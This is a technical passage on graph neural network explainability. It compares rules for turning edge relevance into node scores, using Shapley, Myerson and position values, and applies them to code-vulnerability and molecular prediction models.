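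Some methods combine the directions earlier. He, Ji and Huang (2023) report in *ILLUMINATI* that GNNExplainer and PGExplainer average the mask values for the two directions of an undirected edge. Their own method lets the user choose another function, which in their experience can improve the explanations. Averaging also removes the information that the sender and receiver rules need. For example, if we know only that the relevance of C–P totals 2, we can't tell that 1.5 of it belongs to the direction from P to C.

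### The rules in Ganz and colleagues' two studies

Ganz and colleagues compared twelve explanation methods for vulnerability detectors. To convert edge relevance to node scores for the nine feature-based methods, they "propagate the corresponding relevance scores of edges to adjacent nodes". For GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GNN-LRP, they "propagate relevance scores assigned to edges and walks to adjacent nodes". Their description of the methods gives no formula for the propagation.

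"Propagate" could mean any of the symmetric rules. The plain sum is perhaps the most natural reading, and it ranks nodes in the same order as the equal split. The mean also fits the wording but could rank them differently.

It is also unclear which edge scores the feature-based methods had to propagate. Ganz and colleagues mention only node features when they describe SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. If there were no edge features to score, the conversion would have had no effect on the nine feature-based methods, and the choice of rule would have mattered only for the three graph-specific ones.

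For walks there is a further choice. Each of the three walks in the four-node example has a relevance of 1, and there are at least three sensible ways to pass this on:

| Conversion of walks | P | C | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every node on a walk gets its full relevance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| A walk divides its relevance equally among its three positions | 1.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Walks are added up into edge scores, then split equally | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

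P ranks first only if each walk divides its relevance among its positions, because P–C–P visits P twice. The route through edge scores ranks C first, since every edge has C at one end. *FlowX* (2022) covers the first half of this route, from walk scores to edge scores. It scores message flows, its name for walks through the layers of a network, multiplies each flow's scores by learned weights, and adds up the flows that use the same edge in the same layer. In the four-node example, with the walk scores above, the edge from P to C would get 3 in the first layer and each edge out of C would get 1 in the second.

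A later study by some of the same researchers, *Hunting for Truth* (Ganz, Rall and colleagues, 2023), is more specific. For GNNExplainer, it gives each node the harmonic mean of its adjacent edges' scores. It doesn't state a rule for PGExplainer, although PGExplainer also scores edges.

They also don't give a reason for using the harmonic mean. The 2021 study used it in the opposite direction, to score an edge from the nodes at its two ends, on the grounds that an edge is important only if both ends are similarly important. That is plausible for an edge, which cannot exist without both ends, but much less so for a node with ten edges. For example, a call to memcpy can still be unsafe when some of the syntax edges around it are irrelevant.

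GNNExplainer's masks are never negative, so they avoid the worst failures. But the harmonic mean strongly favours nodes with few edges, which in a syntax tree are often leaves such as names and numbers. This could suit a study that looks for specific lines of code, but the effect would come from the rule, not from GNNExplainer.

The goal of *Hunting for Truth* is to rank lines of code, so it needs a second conversion, from nodes to lines. Nodes high up in a syntax tree span many lines. A node for a whole function covers all of the function's lines, while a node for a variable covers one. The 2021 study had observed that the higher nodes collect relevance from the nodes below them, so without a correction they would dominate. Ganz, Rall and colleagues therefore divide the relevance $s_v$ of each node by the number of lines $n_v$ that it spans. A line's score is the sum over all nodes whose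 code includes it:

$$\text{score of line } \ell = \sum_{v \text{ covers } \ell} \frac{s_v}{n_v}$$

The running example contains a nine-line function that measures the length of a string. The function contains a four-line loop, and one line of the loop increases a counter. If the nodes for the function, the loop and the counter have relevances of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, and each relevance is divided by the number of lines its node covers, the counter's line gets 0.9/9 + 0.4/4 + 0.3/1 = 0.5. A line in the function but outside the loop gets 0.9/9 = 0.1. Without the division, these scores would be 1.6 and 0.9, so the function alone would give every line in it a high score.

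This step splits the node's score equally among its lines and preserves the total, so the nine lines of the function receive 0.1 each, or 0.9 together. The harmonic mean in the previous step does not preserve the total. The two steps may also correct for the same thing twice, because a node that spans many lines often has many edges, and the harmonic mean will already have lowered its score.

After the conversion, the study rescales the line scores to between 0 and 1 and keeps the ten highest-scoring lines. The selection therefore depends only on the order of the lines, which a different conversion rule can change.

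### Illuminati

Illuminati, the explanation tool that He, Ji and Huang built for security analysts, has a more elaborate rule that uses both edges and node features. Like GNNExplainer, it learns a mask value between 0 and 1 for every edge. It also learns one for every feature of every node, whereas GNNExplainer learns one value per feature and applies it to all nodes. During training, Illuminati pushes most of the values towards 0 or 1 before applying them to the graph, because edges with intermediate values could give the network misleading input.

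The paper first considers a geometric mean. If $P(i,j)$ is the mask value of the edge from $i$ to $j$, $d_i$ is the number of edges leaving $i$, and $\omega_{x_i}$ is the geometric mean of the mask values of $i$'s features, the node's score is

$$\omega_i = \omega_{x_i}\Big(\prod_{j} P(i,j)\Big)^{1/d_i}$$

He, Ji and Huang reject this formula for two reasons. Unimportant edges lower the score of a node that also has important ones, which is a general weakness of means. The formula also uses only outgoing edges, so it ignores how nodes interact.

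Their final rule scores messages instead. A message is important if both the edge and the features of the sender are:

$$\omega_{(i,j)} = P(i,j)\,\omega_{x_i}$$

Each node then gets two intermediate scores, one from the messages it sends and one from those it receives:

$$\omega_i^{\text{out}} = \text{Agg}_1\{\omega_{(i,j)}\}, \qquad \omega_i^{\text{in}} = \text{Agg}_1\{\omega_{(j,i)}\}$$

A second function combines them into $\omega_i = \text{Agg}_2\{\omega_i^{\text{out}}, \omega_i^{\text{in}}\}$. Users can choose both functions. The paper suggests the maximum for the first, and its experiments use the maximum for the second.

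Made-up mask values for the four-node example illustrate the effect of the change. Suppose the value is 0.9 for the edge from P to C, 0.6 for the edge from C to P, 0.3 for each edge from C to Q and R, and 0.1 for each edge from Q and R to C. The features of P have a value of 0.8, and those of the other nodes have a value of 0.2.

| Rule | P | C | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean, outgoing edges only | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
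| Messages sent (maximum) | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Messages received (maximum) | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Final score (maximum of the two) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

C's own features are unimportant, so it scores low as a sender, but it receives the most important message in the graph. This is an advantage over scores computed from the input features alone, which were zero for C. The tie between P and C is a usual side effect of taking the maximum.

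### The missed node

The paper's main example of what edge scores can miss is a program with a "double free" vulnerability, which releases the same memory twice, first on line 9 and again on line 12. An analyst needs to see both lines. GNNExplainer marked the edges from line 4 to line 9 and from line 5 to line 9 as important, but its explanation left out line 12 because none of that line's edges scored highly. Methods that score nodes directly can also miss line 12, as PGM-Explainer did when it picked lines 5, 9 and 11.

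None of the rules in the first table would have helped. If all of a node's edges have low scores, their mean and maximum are also low, and their sum is high only if there are many edges. Illuminati's formula cannot raise the score either. It multiplies each edge's mask value by a number between 0 and 1, so with the maximum or the mean, a node never scores higher than its highest-scoring edge. The additional information about features can move line 12 up the ranking only if it lowers the other nodes' scores more, or if learning the two kinds of mask together produces different edge values.

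### Illuminati's results

He, Ji and Huang tested this on two data sets of smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) and three of vulnerable C code. They kept the top half of the nodes in each contract, or the top six nodes in each piece of code, together with all the edges between them. They then counted how often the network's prediction stayed the same. They also ran Illuminati with only its edge scores and only its feature scores. The percentages were:

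| Data set | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | Illuminati, edges only | Illuminati, features only | Illuminati |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts: reentrancy | 81.3 | 84.9 | 83.4 | 67.4 | 93.4 |
| Contracts: infinite loop | 72.0 | 73.6 | 72.8 | 72.0 | 78.2 |
| Code: double free | 81.7 | 90.1 | 82.9 | 83.5 | 88.0 |
| Code: use after free | 74.9 | 77.2 | 74.9 | 81.4 | 80.8 |
| Code: NULL pointer | 85.0 | 92.2 | 80.2 | 95.5 | 97.3 |

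The paper's main reported improvement is 10.3 percentage points, from 77.3% to 87.6%. The lower number matches the average of all three competing methods, including PGM-Explainer, which did worst. PGExplainer alone averaged 83.6%, so Illuminati's lead over the best competitor was about four points. Unlike PGExplainer, Illuminati doesn't need access to the numbers inside the network, which is an advantage for analysts who only have a finished model.

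The columns for edges and features are the most useful part of the experiment for judging conversion rules. With edges only, Illuminati averaged 78.8%, almost the same as GNNExplainer's 79.0%, so its way of aggregating edge scores evidently brought little benefit by itself. Adding the feature scores raised the average by almost nine percentage points. In the "use after free" data, the feature scores alone did slightly better than the combination. Researchers who want better node scores from edge masks should therefore probably add feature relevance before refining the conversion rule.

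This test is fairly lenient. The contract graphs have fewer than five nodes on average, and the "NULL pointer" graphs have about nine, so six nodes make up most or all of a typical graph. The networks also make a prediction for an empty graph, "vulnerable" for contracts and "benign" for code. When the full graph has the same label, the prediction may stay the same even if the explanation is useless. He, Ji and Huang exclude these graphs from another test, which measures the smallest number of nodes that preserves the prediction. Illuminati needed the fewest nodes on four of the five data sets, for example 1.4 on average for "NULL pointer" compared with 2.8 for GNNExplainer. The exception was "double free", where PGExplainer needed 5.9 and Illuminati 6.4.

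The results on other data were closer. On the Mutagenicity molecules, the explanations preserved 72.0% of predictions, compared with 69.9% for GNNExplainer. On a second set of molecules, they preserved 76.7%, compared with 76.2% for PGExplainer. On an artificial data set with two patterns, all four methods scored 41.0%. The network probably assigned every five-node subgraph to the same class, in which case the test could not distinguish between methods.

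In one case study, of a program that uses memory after releasing it, Illuminati highlighted the lines that a person would also pick. But when the network was given only the highlighted part, its confidence that the program was vulnerable fell from 0.980 to 0.014. The competing methods did slightly worse. The explanation may still help an analyst find the bug, but it is hard to argue that the highlighted nodes were enough for the network's prediction.

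### Other rules in use

The most widespread rule may be to include a node in the explanation if at least one of its edges is selected, though authors don't regard this as a rule. It is the maximum rule followed by a threshold. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) notes that many explainers only look for edges because choosing the important edges also determines the nodes. *Explain Graph Neural Networks to Understand Weighted Graph Features in Node Classification* likewise keeps the $k$ highest-scored edges and the nodes they connect. In the four-node example, keeping one edge selects P and C, and no threshold selects P alone.

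Llorente and colleagues use the sender rule to measure how important each neighbour is when a GNN classifies a node. They take edge scores from PGExplainer and assign the score of an edge from $i$ to $j$ to node $i$, reasoning that the edge can be important only if the information coming from $i$ is. The rule fits their question well because they ask about neighbours as sources of information and leave the classified node out of the ranking.

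The argument is weaker for nodes that pass on information from others. In the four-node example, C sends messages along three edges, but everything it sends comes from P. The sender rule gives P and C 1.5 each, so the relay scores as high as the source. The paper's wording is also ambiguous about how to score a node with several outgoing edges. Adding the edge scores produces this tie, while taking the largest would give C only 0.5 and rank P first.

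For GNNExplainer, Llorente and colleagues avoided the conversion. They used the implementation in PyG, a widely used software library for GNNs, which can learn a mask over nodes instead of edges. They also read the mask values before the final function squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1, because high values become hard to tell apart afterwards. For example, 4 and 6 become 0.982 and 0.998. (These raw values can be negative, so anyone who does the same with an edge mask should not use a geometric or harmonic mean.)

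Benchmarks can also avoid the conversion, as Nerini and colleagues did by keeping feature and edge scores separate. Longa and colleagues define node masks and edge masks as two kinds of explanation, and StellarGraph's demonstration calculates node and edge importance separately.

Learning a node mask directly avoids the arbitrary choice of a rule, but it measures something slightly different. A mask that multiplies each node's features cannot detect C's importance in the four-node example. C's feature is 0, so multiplying it by any number leaves the output at 3. An edge mask followed by any of the eight rules can at least give C a score, because removing C's edges changes the output.

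## Whether the node scores add up and divide credit fairly

The equal split preserves the total of the edge scores. In the four-node example, the integrated gradients edge scores total 3, which is the network's output. But the features also have scores, and P's feature alone gets 3 from gradient times input. Illuminati's node scores cover both features and edges. If such scores were computed by adding the feature and edge scores, they would total 6, twice the network's output.

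### How often the prediction is counted

How large the error is depends on the method and the number of layers. The derivations in this subsection and the next two are original to this text, but they need only Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. A function is homogeneous of degree $k$ if multiplying all its inputs by a positive number $\lambda$ multiplies its output by $\lambda^k$. For such a function, Euler's theorem states that

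$$\sum_i z_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i} = k\,f(z)$$

The left side is the sum of all gradient-times-input scores.

Take a GNN with $L$ message-passing layers, ReLU activations and no biases, and treat every entry of the adjacency matrix as a free variable. If all features double, the numbers in every layer double, because a ReLU lets a positive factor through unchanged. The output therefore doubles too. If all edge weights double instead, the numbers double after the first layer, quadruple after the second, and grow by a factor of $2^L$ after the last. So the output has degree 1 in the features and degree $L$ in the edges:

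$$\sum_{n,j} x_{n,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{n,j}} = f, \qquad \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{ij}} = L f$$

Adding the feature and edge scores counts the prediction $L+1$ times. In the four-node example, the feature scores sum to 3 and the edge scores to 6, so the total is 9, while the output is 3.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) describe the same asymmetry differently in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*. They prove that a graph convolutional network with ReLUs is locally linear in the features when the edges are fixed, but not in the edges if it has more than one layer. With $M$ layers, the output can contain powers of the adjacency matrix up to $A^M$. They conclude that one fixed number per edge cannot faithfully describe how the output responds to changes in the edges, and they build an explanation method from powers of the matrix.

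If only the total is wrong, dividing the edge scores by $L$ fixes it. For a network of this kind, integrated gradients gives exactly these divided scores when it strengthens the edges from zero with the features fixed. At a fraction $\tau$ of the way along the path, each edge's gradient is $\tau^{L-1}$ times its final value, and the average of $\tau^{L-1}$ between 0 and 1 is $1/L$. In the example, the gradient scores of 4, 1 and 1 become 2, 0.5 and 0.5. One backward pass therefore gives the exact integrated-gradients scores without intermediate points. Feng and colleagues cite a proof by Hesse and colleagues of a similar shortcut for bias-free networks in general.

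### The fixed share of the edges

Integrated gradients can also vary features and edges together, from a baseline where both are zero. The scores then sum to the output once, so nothing is double-counted. But Euler's theorem also determines how the total is divided. At a fraction $\tau$ of the path, the output is $\tau^{L+1} f$, and the edges' part of the integral is

$$\int_0^1 L\,\tau^{L} f\,d\tau = \frac{L}{L+1}\,f$$

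The features get the remaining $1/(L+1)$. In the four-node example, C–P gets 4/3 and C–Q and C–R get 1/3 each, so the edges get 2 in total. P's feature gets 1.

This ratio is the same for every input graph and every set of trained weights. In a four-layer network, the edges receive 80% of each prediction even if the training labels were random. If a chemist computed these scores for a set of molecules and found that bonds matter four times as much as atoms, that result would reflect only the number of layers. The scores of individual edges and features, and sums of absolute values, do depend on the data.

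The ratio comes from using the straight path. If the path strengthens the edges first, while all features are zero, the output stays at zero, so the edges get no credit and the features get all 3 units. If the path raises the features first, the edges get all 3 units. Both paths give complete scores, so completeness doesn't determine how much credit the edges should get.

The choice changes which node ranks first. Splitting the three edge scores equally and adding P's feature score gives P 5/3, C 1, and Q and R 1/6 each. With edge relevance alone, C came first with 1.5 and P second with 1.

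### Biases, self-loops and normalisation

Most trained networks have biases, and the fixed ratio no longer holds with them. Suppose the four-node network adds 0.5 to every node's number after the first step. Each of the six messages in the second step then carries an extra 0.5, so the output rises from 3 to 6. The extra 3 units depend on the edges but not on any feature, so integrated gradients assigns them all to the edges, which brings the edges' share to 5 of the 6 units. A constant added to the final output is credited to neither the edges nor the features, because it is already present at the baseline.

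Self-loops have the opposite effect if the program treats them as a fixed part of the network. The output of the four-node example with self-loops is

$$x_P(1 + 2a + a^2 + ab + ac)$$

which equals 6. The first term needs no edge, so all of it goes to P's feature. The edges get half of the next term and two thirds of the rest, for a total of 3, and P's feature gets the other 3. The ratio now does depend on the graph, and for a person without contacts the features would get everything. Counting the self-loops as edges restores the share of two thirds.

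Degree normalisation causes a bigger change. A graph convolutional network divides each adjacency entry by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees. If the program recalculates the degrees from the edge weights and there are no self-loops, doubling all weights also doubles all degrees, so the normalised entries stay the same. The output is then homogeneous of degree 0 in the edge weights, so the edges' gradient-times-weight scores sum to zero.

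Averaging over neighbours has the same property and gives simpler numbers. If the nodes in the example average their neighbours' numbers instead of adding them, the output is 1, and the edge scores are 2/3 for C–P and −1/3 each for C–Q and C–R. The negative scores make sense because strengthening C–Q gives Q's empty message more weight in C's average and P's message less. But integrated gradients from a graph without edges also gives edge scores that sum to zero, although the output rises from 0 to 1. The whole rise is a jump that occurs when the first faint edges appear, and the integral does not include it.

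Treating the normalised entries as the free variables avoids the jump and restores the factor $L$. However, setting one entry to zero no longer corresponds to deleting an edge, because deleting an edge also changes the degrees and therefore the neighbouring entries.

### Dividing each product among its factors

Gradients overcount because they give every factor of a product credit for the whole product. In *GOAt*, Lu, Mills and colleagues (2024) split the credit among the factors instead. They write the network's output as a sum of products of adjacency entries, features and weights. If one of these products is $10A_{11}A_{12}A_{23}$ and all three edges are present, its value is 10. Removing any one edge makes it 0, so they regard the edges as equally responsible and give each 10/3. An edge's score is the sum of its shares from all the products that contain it.

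In the four-node example, each of the three walks is a product of two adjacency entries and P's feature, and each factor gets 1/3. The edge C–P gets 2/3 from the walk P–C–P, which crosses it once in each direction, and 1/3 from each of the other two walks, for a total of 4/3. These scores match those from integrated gradients applied to features and edges together, which also gives the edges two thirds of the credit.

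The two methods can differ when a walk repeats an entry. The three-step walk P–C–P–C uses the entry for messages from P to C twice and the reverse entry once. GOAt's basic formula counts each distinct variable once, so with the features fixed it gives each entry half the credit. Its formula for large graphs counts every occurrence, so it gives them 2/3 and 1/3, as integrated gradients would. The equal split suits a question about whether the edge exists, and the unequal split suits a question about its weight.

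GOAt's treatment of ReLUs is harder to justify. It treats each ReLU as one more factor, equal to the ratio of its output to its input. For a network with three graph convolutions and a two-layer classifier, a typical product has eight variables: three adjacency entries, one feature and four ReLU factors, so half of the credit first goes to the ReLUs. GOAt then divides each ReLU's share equally among the node's nonzero features and the edges close enough to have affected it. An edge that lowered the ReLU's input gets as much credit as one that raised it. The total is preserved, but this part of the division depends little on each edge's actual effect.

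Biases also need a correction, because they can make the network's output nonzero even when all features and edges are zero. GOAt subtracts each edge's share of this output. The scores are meant to sum to the difference between the outputs with and without the inputs.

In the experiments, Lu, Mills and colleagues treat the features as constants, which moves all their credit to the edges. This avoids double counting and gives scores of 2, 0.5 and 0.5 in the four-node example. On three graph classification data sets, removing GOAt's top edges lowered the predicted probability more than removing the top edges chosen by any of six competing methods, at every explanation size tested. GOAt needs no training and gives the same result on every run. On two of the data sets, its explanations also separated the classes better than the original graphs did. This may be because GOAt removes noise, but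 an explanation can also exaggerate how clearly the network distinguishes the classes, so I would give this result less weight.

### The Myerson value

Scores with the right total can still divide it badly. Cooperative game theory studies how to divide a joint gain among players, and it offers explicit conditions for a fair division. The players here are nodes, and a function $v$ gives the worth of every set of nodes. The obvious choice for a GNN is its output on the subgraph that consists of those nodes and the edges between them. A node's Shapley value, like an edge's, is the average increase it brings over all the orders in which the players can join:

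$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(B_i(\pi)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(B_i(\pi)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ runs over the $n!$ orders of the $n$ nodes, and $B_i(\pi)$ is the set of nodes that come before $i$.

Roger Myerson adapted this in 1977 to players who can cooperate only along the edges of a graph. If a set falls into several disconnected pieces, its worth is the sum of what the pieces are worth separately:

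$$v^G(S) = \sum_{C} v(C)$$

where $C$ runs over the connected pieces of $S$. The Myerson value is the Shapley value calculated with $v^G$.

In the four-node example, a set is worth nothing unless it contains both P and C. Those two alone are worth 1, from the walk P–C–P. Adding Q or R to a set that contains P and C increases its worth by 1, because each completes another walk. P and C split the credit for the first walk equally, and the three nodes in each of the other walks do the same. P and C therefore get 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 7/6 each, and Q and R get 1/3 each.

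*GStarX* (2022) recounts that two conditions uniquely determine the Myerson value. Component efficiency requires the scores in each connected piece of the graph to sum to that piece's worth. Fairness requires that deleting an edge change the scores of its two end nodes by the same amount. In the example, deleting C–Q lowers C from 7/6 to 5/6 and Q from 1/3 to 0, a loss of 1/3 for each. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) gets the same value from a different list of conditions, with additivity of disconnected pieces in place of component efficiency.

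For GNNs, ordinary Shapley values of nodes have the same fairness property as the Myerson value, so fairness is a weaker reason for choosing the Myerson value than it sounds. Deleting an edge changes the network's output only on sets of nodes that contain both ends of the edge. The two end nodes therefore play identical roles in the change, and their Shapley values must change equally.

The two values are often the same. Messages cannot cross between disconnected pieces, so if the output is just the sum of the nodes' final numbers, the pieces' outputs already add up to the total. The values differ if the readout takes an average or a nonlinear classifier follows it. A constant in the classifier also creates an unwanted difference. If the network adds 0.5 to every output, the constant alone contributes 5 to the Myerson worth of ten isolated atoms. Adding probabilities is also a problem, since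 two pieces with a probability of 0.9 each would be worth 1.8. Subtracting the output for an empty graph first solves the problem with the constant but not the one with probabilities.

### The position value

The position value, which Borm, Owen and Tijs introduced in 1992, makes the edges the players. A set of edges is worth the sum of what the pieces it connects are worth. Each edge gets its Shapley value $\phi_e$, and its two end nodes receive half each:

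$$\pi_i = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{e \ni i} \phi_e$$

This is the equal split applied to Shapley values of edges. The table compares the two values for the four-node example before and after the deletion of C–Q:

| Value | P | C | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myerson, full graph | 1.17 | 1.17 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Myerson, without C–Q | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Position, full graph | 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
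| Position, without C–Q | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

Under the position value, deleting the edge C–Q lowers C's score by 0.5 but Q's by only 0.25. Each node loses 0.25, its half of that edge's value. C loses another 0.25 because the edge C–P is worth less once it no longer leads to Q.

The position value therefore violates Myerson's fairness condition, but Marco Slikker showed in 2005 that it is the only rule that satisfies component efficiency and a different condition, balanced link contributions. For any two nodes, we delete each of the first node's edges on its own, leaving the others in place, and add up the resulting drops in the second node's score. The total must be the same when the two nodes swap roles. Q has one edge, and deleting it lowers C's score by 0.5. C has three edges, and deleting each in turn lowers Q's score by 0.25 for C–P, 0.25 for C–Q and nothing for C–R, which also totals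 0.5.

Neither condition is clearly fairer in general. In practice, they differ in how they treat well-connected nodes. With ten outer nodes instead of three, P and C would each have a Myerson value of 3.5, because neither can produce anything without the other. The position value would give C 5 and P 2.75. The Myerson value is probably more useful to a user who wants to know which atoms the prediction depends on. It also avoids having to divide credit between features and edges, because removing a node removes both. The position value suits a user who starts from edge scores and needs a defensible way to report them by node.

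The defence applies only to edge scores that are Shapley values. Splitting a GNNExplainer mask equally gives scores that satisfy neither condition, except by accident. Nodes that have worth on their own also need separate treatment. In the version of the example with self-loops, P alone produces an output of 1, which can't be credited to any edge and has to go directly to P.

The original definition also causes a problem for graphs with cycles, because it counts an edge only for connecting nodes. A ring of six atoms stays connected when one bond is deleted, so the remaining five bonds would be worth as much as all six. But a GNN's output usually changes when a bond is removed from a ring. The natural adjustment is to define the worth of a set of edges as the GNN's output when only those edges are present. Balanced link contributions still hold under this definition. One can check this for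 a game in which a single set of edges produces all the worth, then extend the result to sums of such games.

### Explainers based on the Myerson value

*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks with Myerson Values for Cheminformatics Approaches* applies the Myerson value to molecular predictions for drug discovery. It colours the atoms in drawings of molecules from two data sets and recommends the method because the atoms' scores add up to the predicted value. This is convenient for chemists because, if a model predicts a solubility, each atom's score is in the same unit as the solubility.

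*Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) makes a different argument for the Myerson value. Ordinary Shapley values require running the network on disconnected fragments, which may be absent from its training data, so its outputs on them may be unreliable. The Myerson value uses only connected subgraphs. This removes some unusual inputs but not all of them. For example, three neighbouring carbon atoms cut from a benzene ring are connected but do not form a molecule.

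Their explainer, MAGE, extends the Myerson value to pairs of nodes, then searches for groups that raise or lower the prediction. Across ten data sets and three GNNs, they report explanation accuracy up to 27.55% higher than the best competing method's. The gain comes from the whole system, including the pairs and the search, so it isn't evidence that Myerson values of single nodes are better than Shapley values.

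*GStarX* rejects the Myerson value in favour of the Hamiache–Navarro value, which also accounts for the graph. The Hamiache–Navarro value replaces fairness with associated consistency, which requires the scores to stay the same when each group's worth is revised to reflect what it could gain by cooperating with others. Choosing between the two values depends on which axiom is more appealing, and experiments can't easily settle that.

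The Myerson value can take much less time to compute exactly. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) describes an algorithm by Skibski and colleagues whose running time grows with the number of connected subgraphs times the number of edges. A chain of 30 atoms has more than a billion sets of atoms, but only 465 of them are connected. The time saved depends on the shape of the graph. If one centre node is joined to 29 others, more than half of all sets are connected.

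For most molecules, approximations are still necessary. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) fits a compact model to the GNN's outputs on subsets of nodes and calculates the scores from that model. Of the first 20 molecules in a benzene data set, only three were small enough for a comparison with exact Myerson values:

| Atoms | Cosine similarity to exact values | Approximate, seconds | Exact, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
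| 8 | 0.912 | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| 13 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 89.3 |
| 14 | 0.988 | 0.76 | 168.9 |

The approximation was close for the two larger molecules and noticeably worse for the smallest. Three molecules are too few to show whether it would be accurate for molecules with 30 atoms, where users would need it most.

### Explainers based on Shapley values of edges

EdgeSHAPer calculates Shapley values for chemical bonds. It estimates each bond's average effect from random samples, so the scores vary slightly from run to run. Mastropietro, Pasculli and Bajorath (2022), in *Protocol to explain graph neural network predictions*, demonstrate it on a network that predicts whether compounds are active against the dopamine D2 receptor. They found that 100 samples per bond gave a good approximation. Explaining a molecule took 1 to 1.5 minutes on a laptop.

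Unlike GNNExplainer's masks, these scores have signs, which *Explainable artificial intelligence reveals divergent learning* describes as the key difference between the two methods.

The protocol also lets users set how far the sum of the scores may deviate from the predicted probability. This is a useful check on the sampling, but the target is slightly off because Shapley values of edges sum to the change in the output when the edges are added, and a classifier also gives some probability to a set of atoms without bonds. If that probability is 0.4 and the prediction is 0.9, exact scores with the bondless graph as the reference would sum to 0.5, and taking more samples would not raise the sum to 0.9.

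Akkas and Azad (2024), in *GNNShap*, scale the idea up to larger graphs. In Cora, the citation network, an average of 159 edges can affect a two-layer network's prediction for one paper, which gives $2^{159}$ possible sets. GNNShap proceeds as follows:

1. Remove the edges whose messages cannot reach the node of interest within the network's layers.
2. Sample thousands of edge sets of every size, with more samples from the small and large sizes.
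3. Run the network on many of these sets at once.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which edges are present, and use its coefficients as the scores.

GraphSVX, an earlier method that scores nodes, samples mainly very small and very large sets. To separate the effect of sampling from the rest, the comparison includes SVXSampler, which uses GraphSVX's way of sampling inside GNNShap's own program. The results for 100 papers in Cora were:

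| Method | Scores | Change after removing the top ten edges (higher is better) | Change after removing the bottom 30% (lower is better) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNShap, 10,000 samples | Edges | 0.206 | 0.009 | 7 |
| SVXSampler | Edges | 0.200 | 0.062 | 24 |
| GraphSVX | Nodes | 0.178 | 0.074 | 908 |
| PGM-Explainer | Nodes | 0.133 | 0.025 | 734 |
| Gradient | Nodes | 0.108 | 0.021 | 0.4 |
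| GNNExplainer | Edges | 0.032 | 0.030 | 96 |

The changes are in the probability of the predicted class. GNNShap also did best on the other five data sets, except that GraphSVX was slightly ahead on PubMed for the top ten edges (0.138 compared with 0.136).

The comparison with the node-based methods is not quite fair because the test removed edges, and Akkas and Azad converted node scores into edge scores by averaging the scores of each edge's two ends. This conversion could partly explain GraphSVX's weaker results, as could its use of only 1,000 samples. The comparison with SVXSampler is fairer because both methods score edges. Sampling sets of every size made little difference in finding the most important edges but helped much more in identifying unimportant ones.

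The signs of GNNShap's scores also seem informative. When the researchers removed the edges with negative scores from Cora, the network became more confident in its predictions. But they acknowledge that their sampling does not guarantee accuracy. The printed formula for the coefficients does not force the scores to sum to the correct total, so a user who relies on completeness should check the sum for each explanation.

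Neither EdgeSHAPer nor GNNShap reports node scores. Splitting each edge's score equally between its two nodes would estimate the adjusted position value, as long as the scores keep their signs until after the split. Akkas and Azad recommend ranking edges by absolute value, which is reasonable for edges. But taking absolute values before the split would make a node whose edge scores cancel out appear important, and the node scores would no longer add up to the original total.

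*Cross-Species Multitask Learning with Molecular and ADME Descriptors*, which predicts how quickly liver enzymes break down a drug, combines EdgeSHAPer's bond scores into scores for molecular fragments instead of nodes. It uses a frequency-weighted average, which suits comparing fragments across many molecules and species but does not preserve the total for any single molecule.

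## What is lost when edges are reduced to node scores

A conversion rule can preserve the total relevance and divide it fairly among nodes, but still lose track of which edges it came from. How much of this information is lost depends mainly on the shape of the graph.

### Different edges, same node scores

Take four nodes joined in a ring, K–L–M–N–K. Very different edge relevances lead to the same node scores under the equal split:

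| K–L | L–M | M–N | N–K | Score of every node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose K and M are statements that read user input, and L and N are calls that copy memory. In the first row, the input from K matters for the call at L, while in the second row, the input from M does. A reviewer who wants to add a length check for the call at L needs to know which row applies, but can't determine this from the node scores.

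The equal split is a linear map from $m$ edge relevances to $n$ node scores. For a connected graph, it loses $m - n$ dimensions if the graph contains a cycle of odd length and $m - n + 1$ if it does not. Each lost dimension is an independent way to change the edge relevances without changing any node score. In the ring, for example, raising the relevance of K–L and M–N and lowering that of the other two edges by the same amount leaves every node score unchanged.

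| Graph | Edges | Nodes | Dimensions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four-node example | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| A triangle | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A ring of six atoms | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Four nodes, all joined to each other | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| A code graph of median size | 1,132 | 333 | at least 799 |

The four-node example loses nothing because each outer node has a single edge, so doubling the node's score gives the edge's relevance. Most small molecules have few rings, so they lose little. The last row uses Ganz and colleagues' median node and edge counts for the data set of ReVeal, one of their vulnerability detectors. Part of the loss in such graphs can come from parallel edges. If a syntax edge and a data flow edge join the same two nodes, relevance can move from one to the other without changing any node score.

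Other conversion rules do not solve the problem. The maximum and the harmonic mean distinguish the third row of the ring from the first two, but not the first from the second. If a graph has more edges than nodes, no continuous rule can give every set of edge relevances its own set of node scores.

Less information is lost when edge relevance is never negative and most edges have zero relevance. A node with a score of 0 then has only irrelevant edges, and if the remaining edges form no cycle, the node scores determine their relevance. If relevance can be negative, a score of 0 doesn't imply that a node's edges are irrelevant, because positive and negative values can cancel.

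### From nodes back to edges

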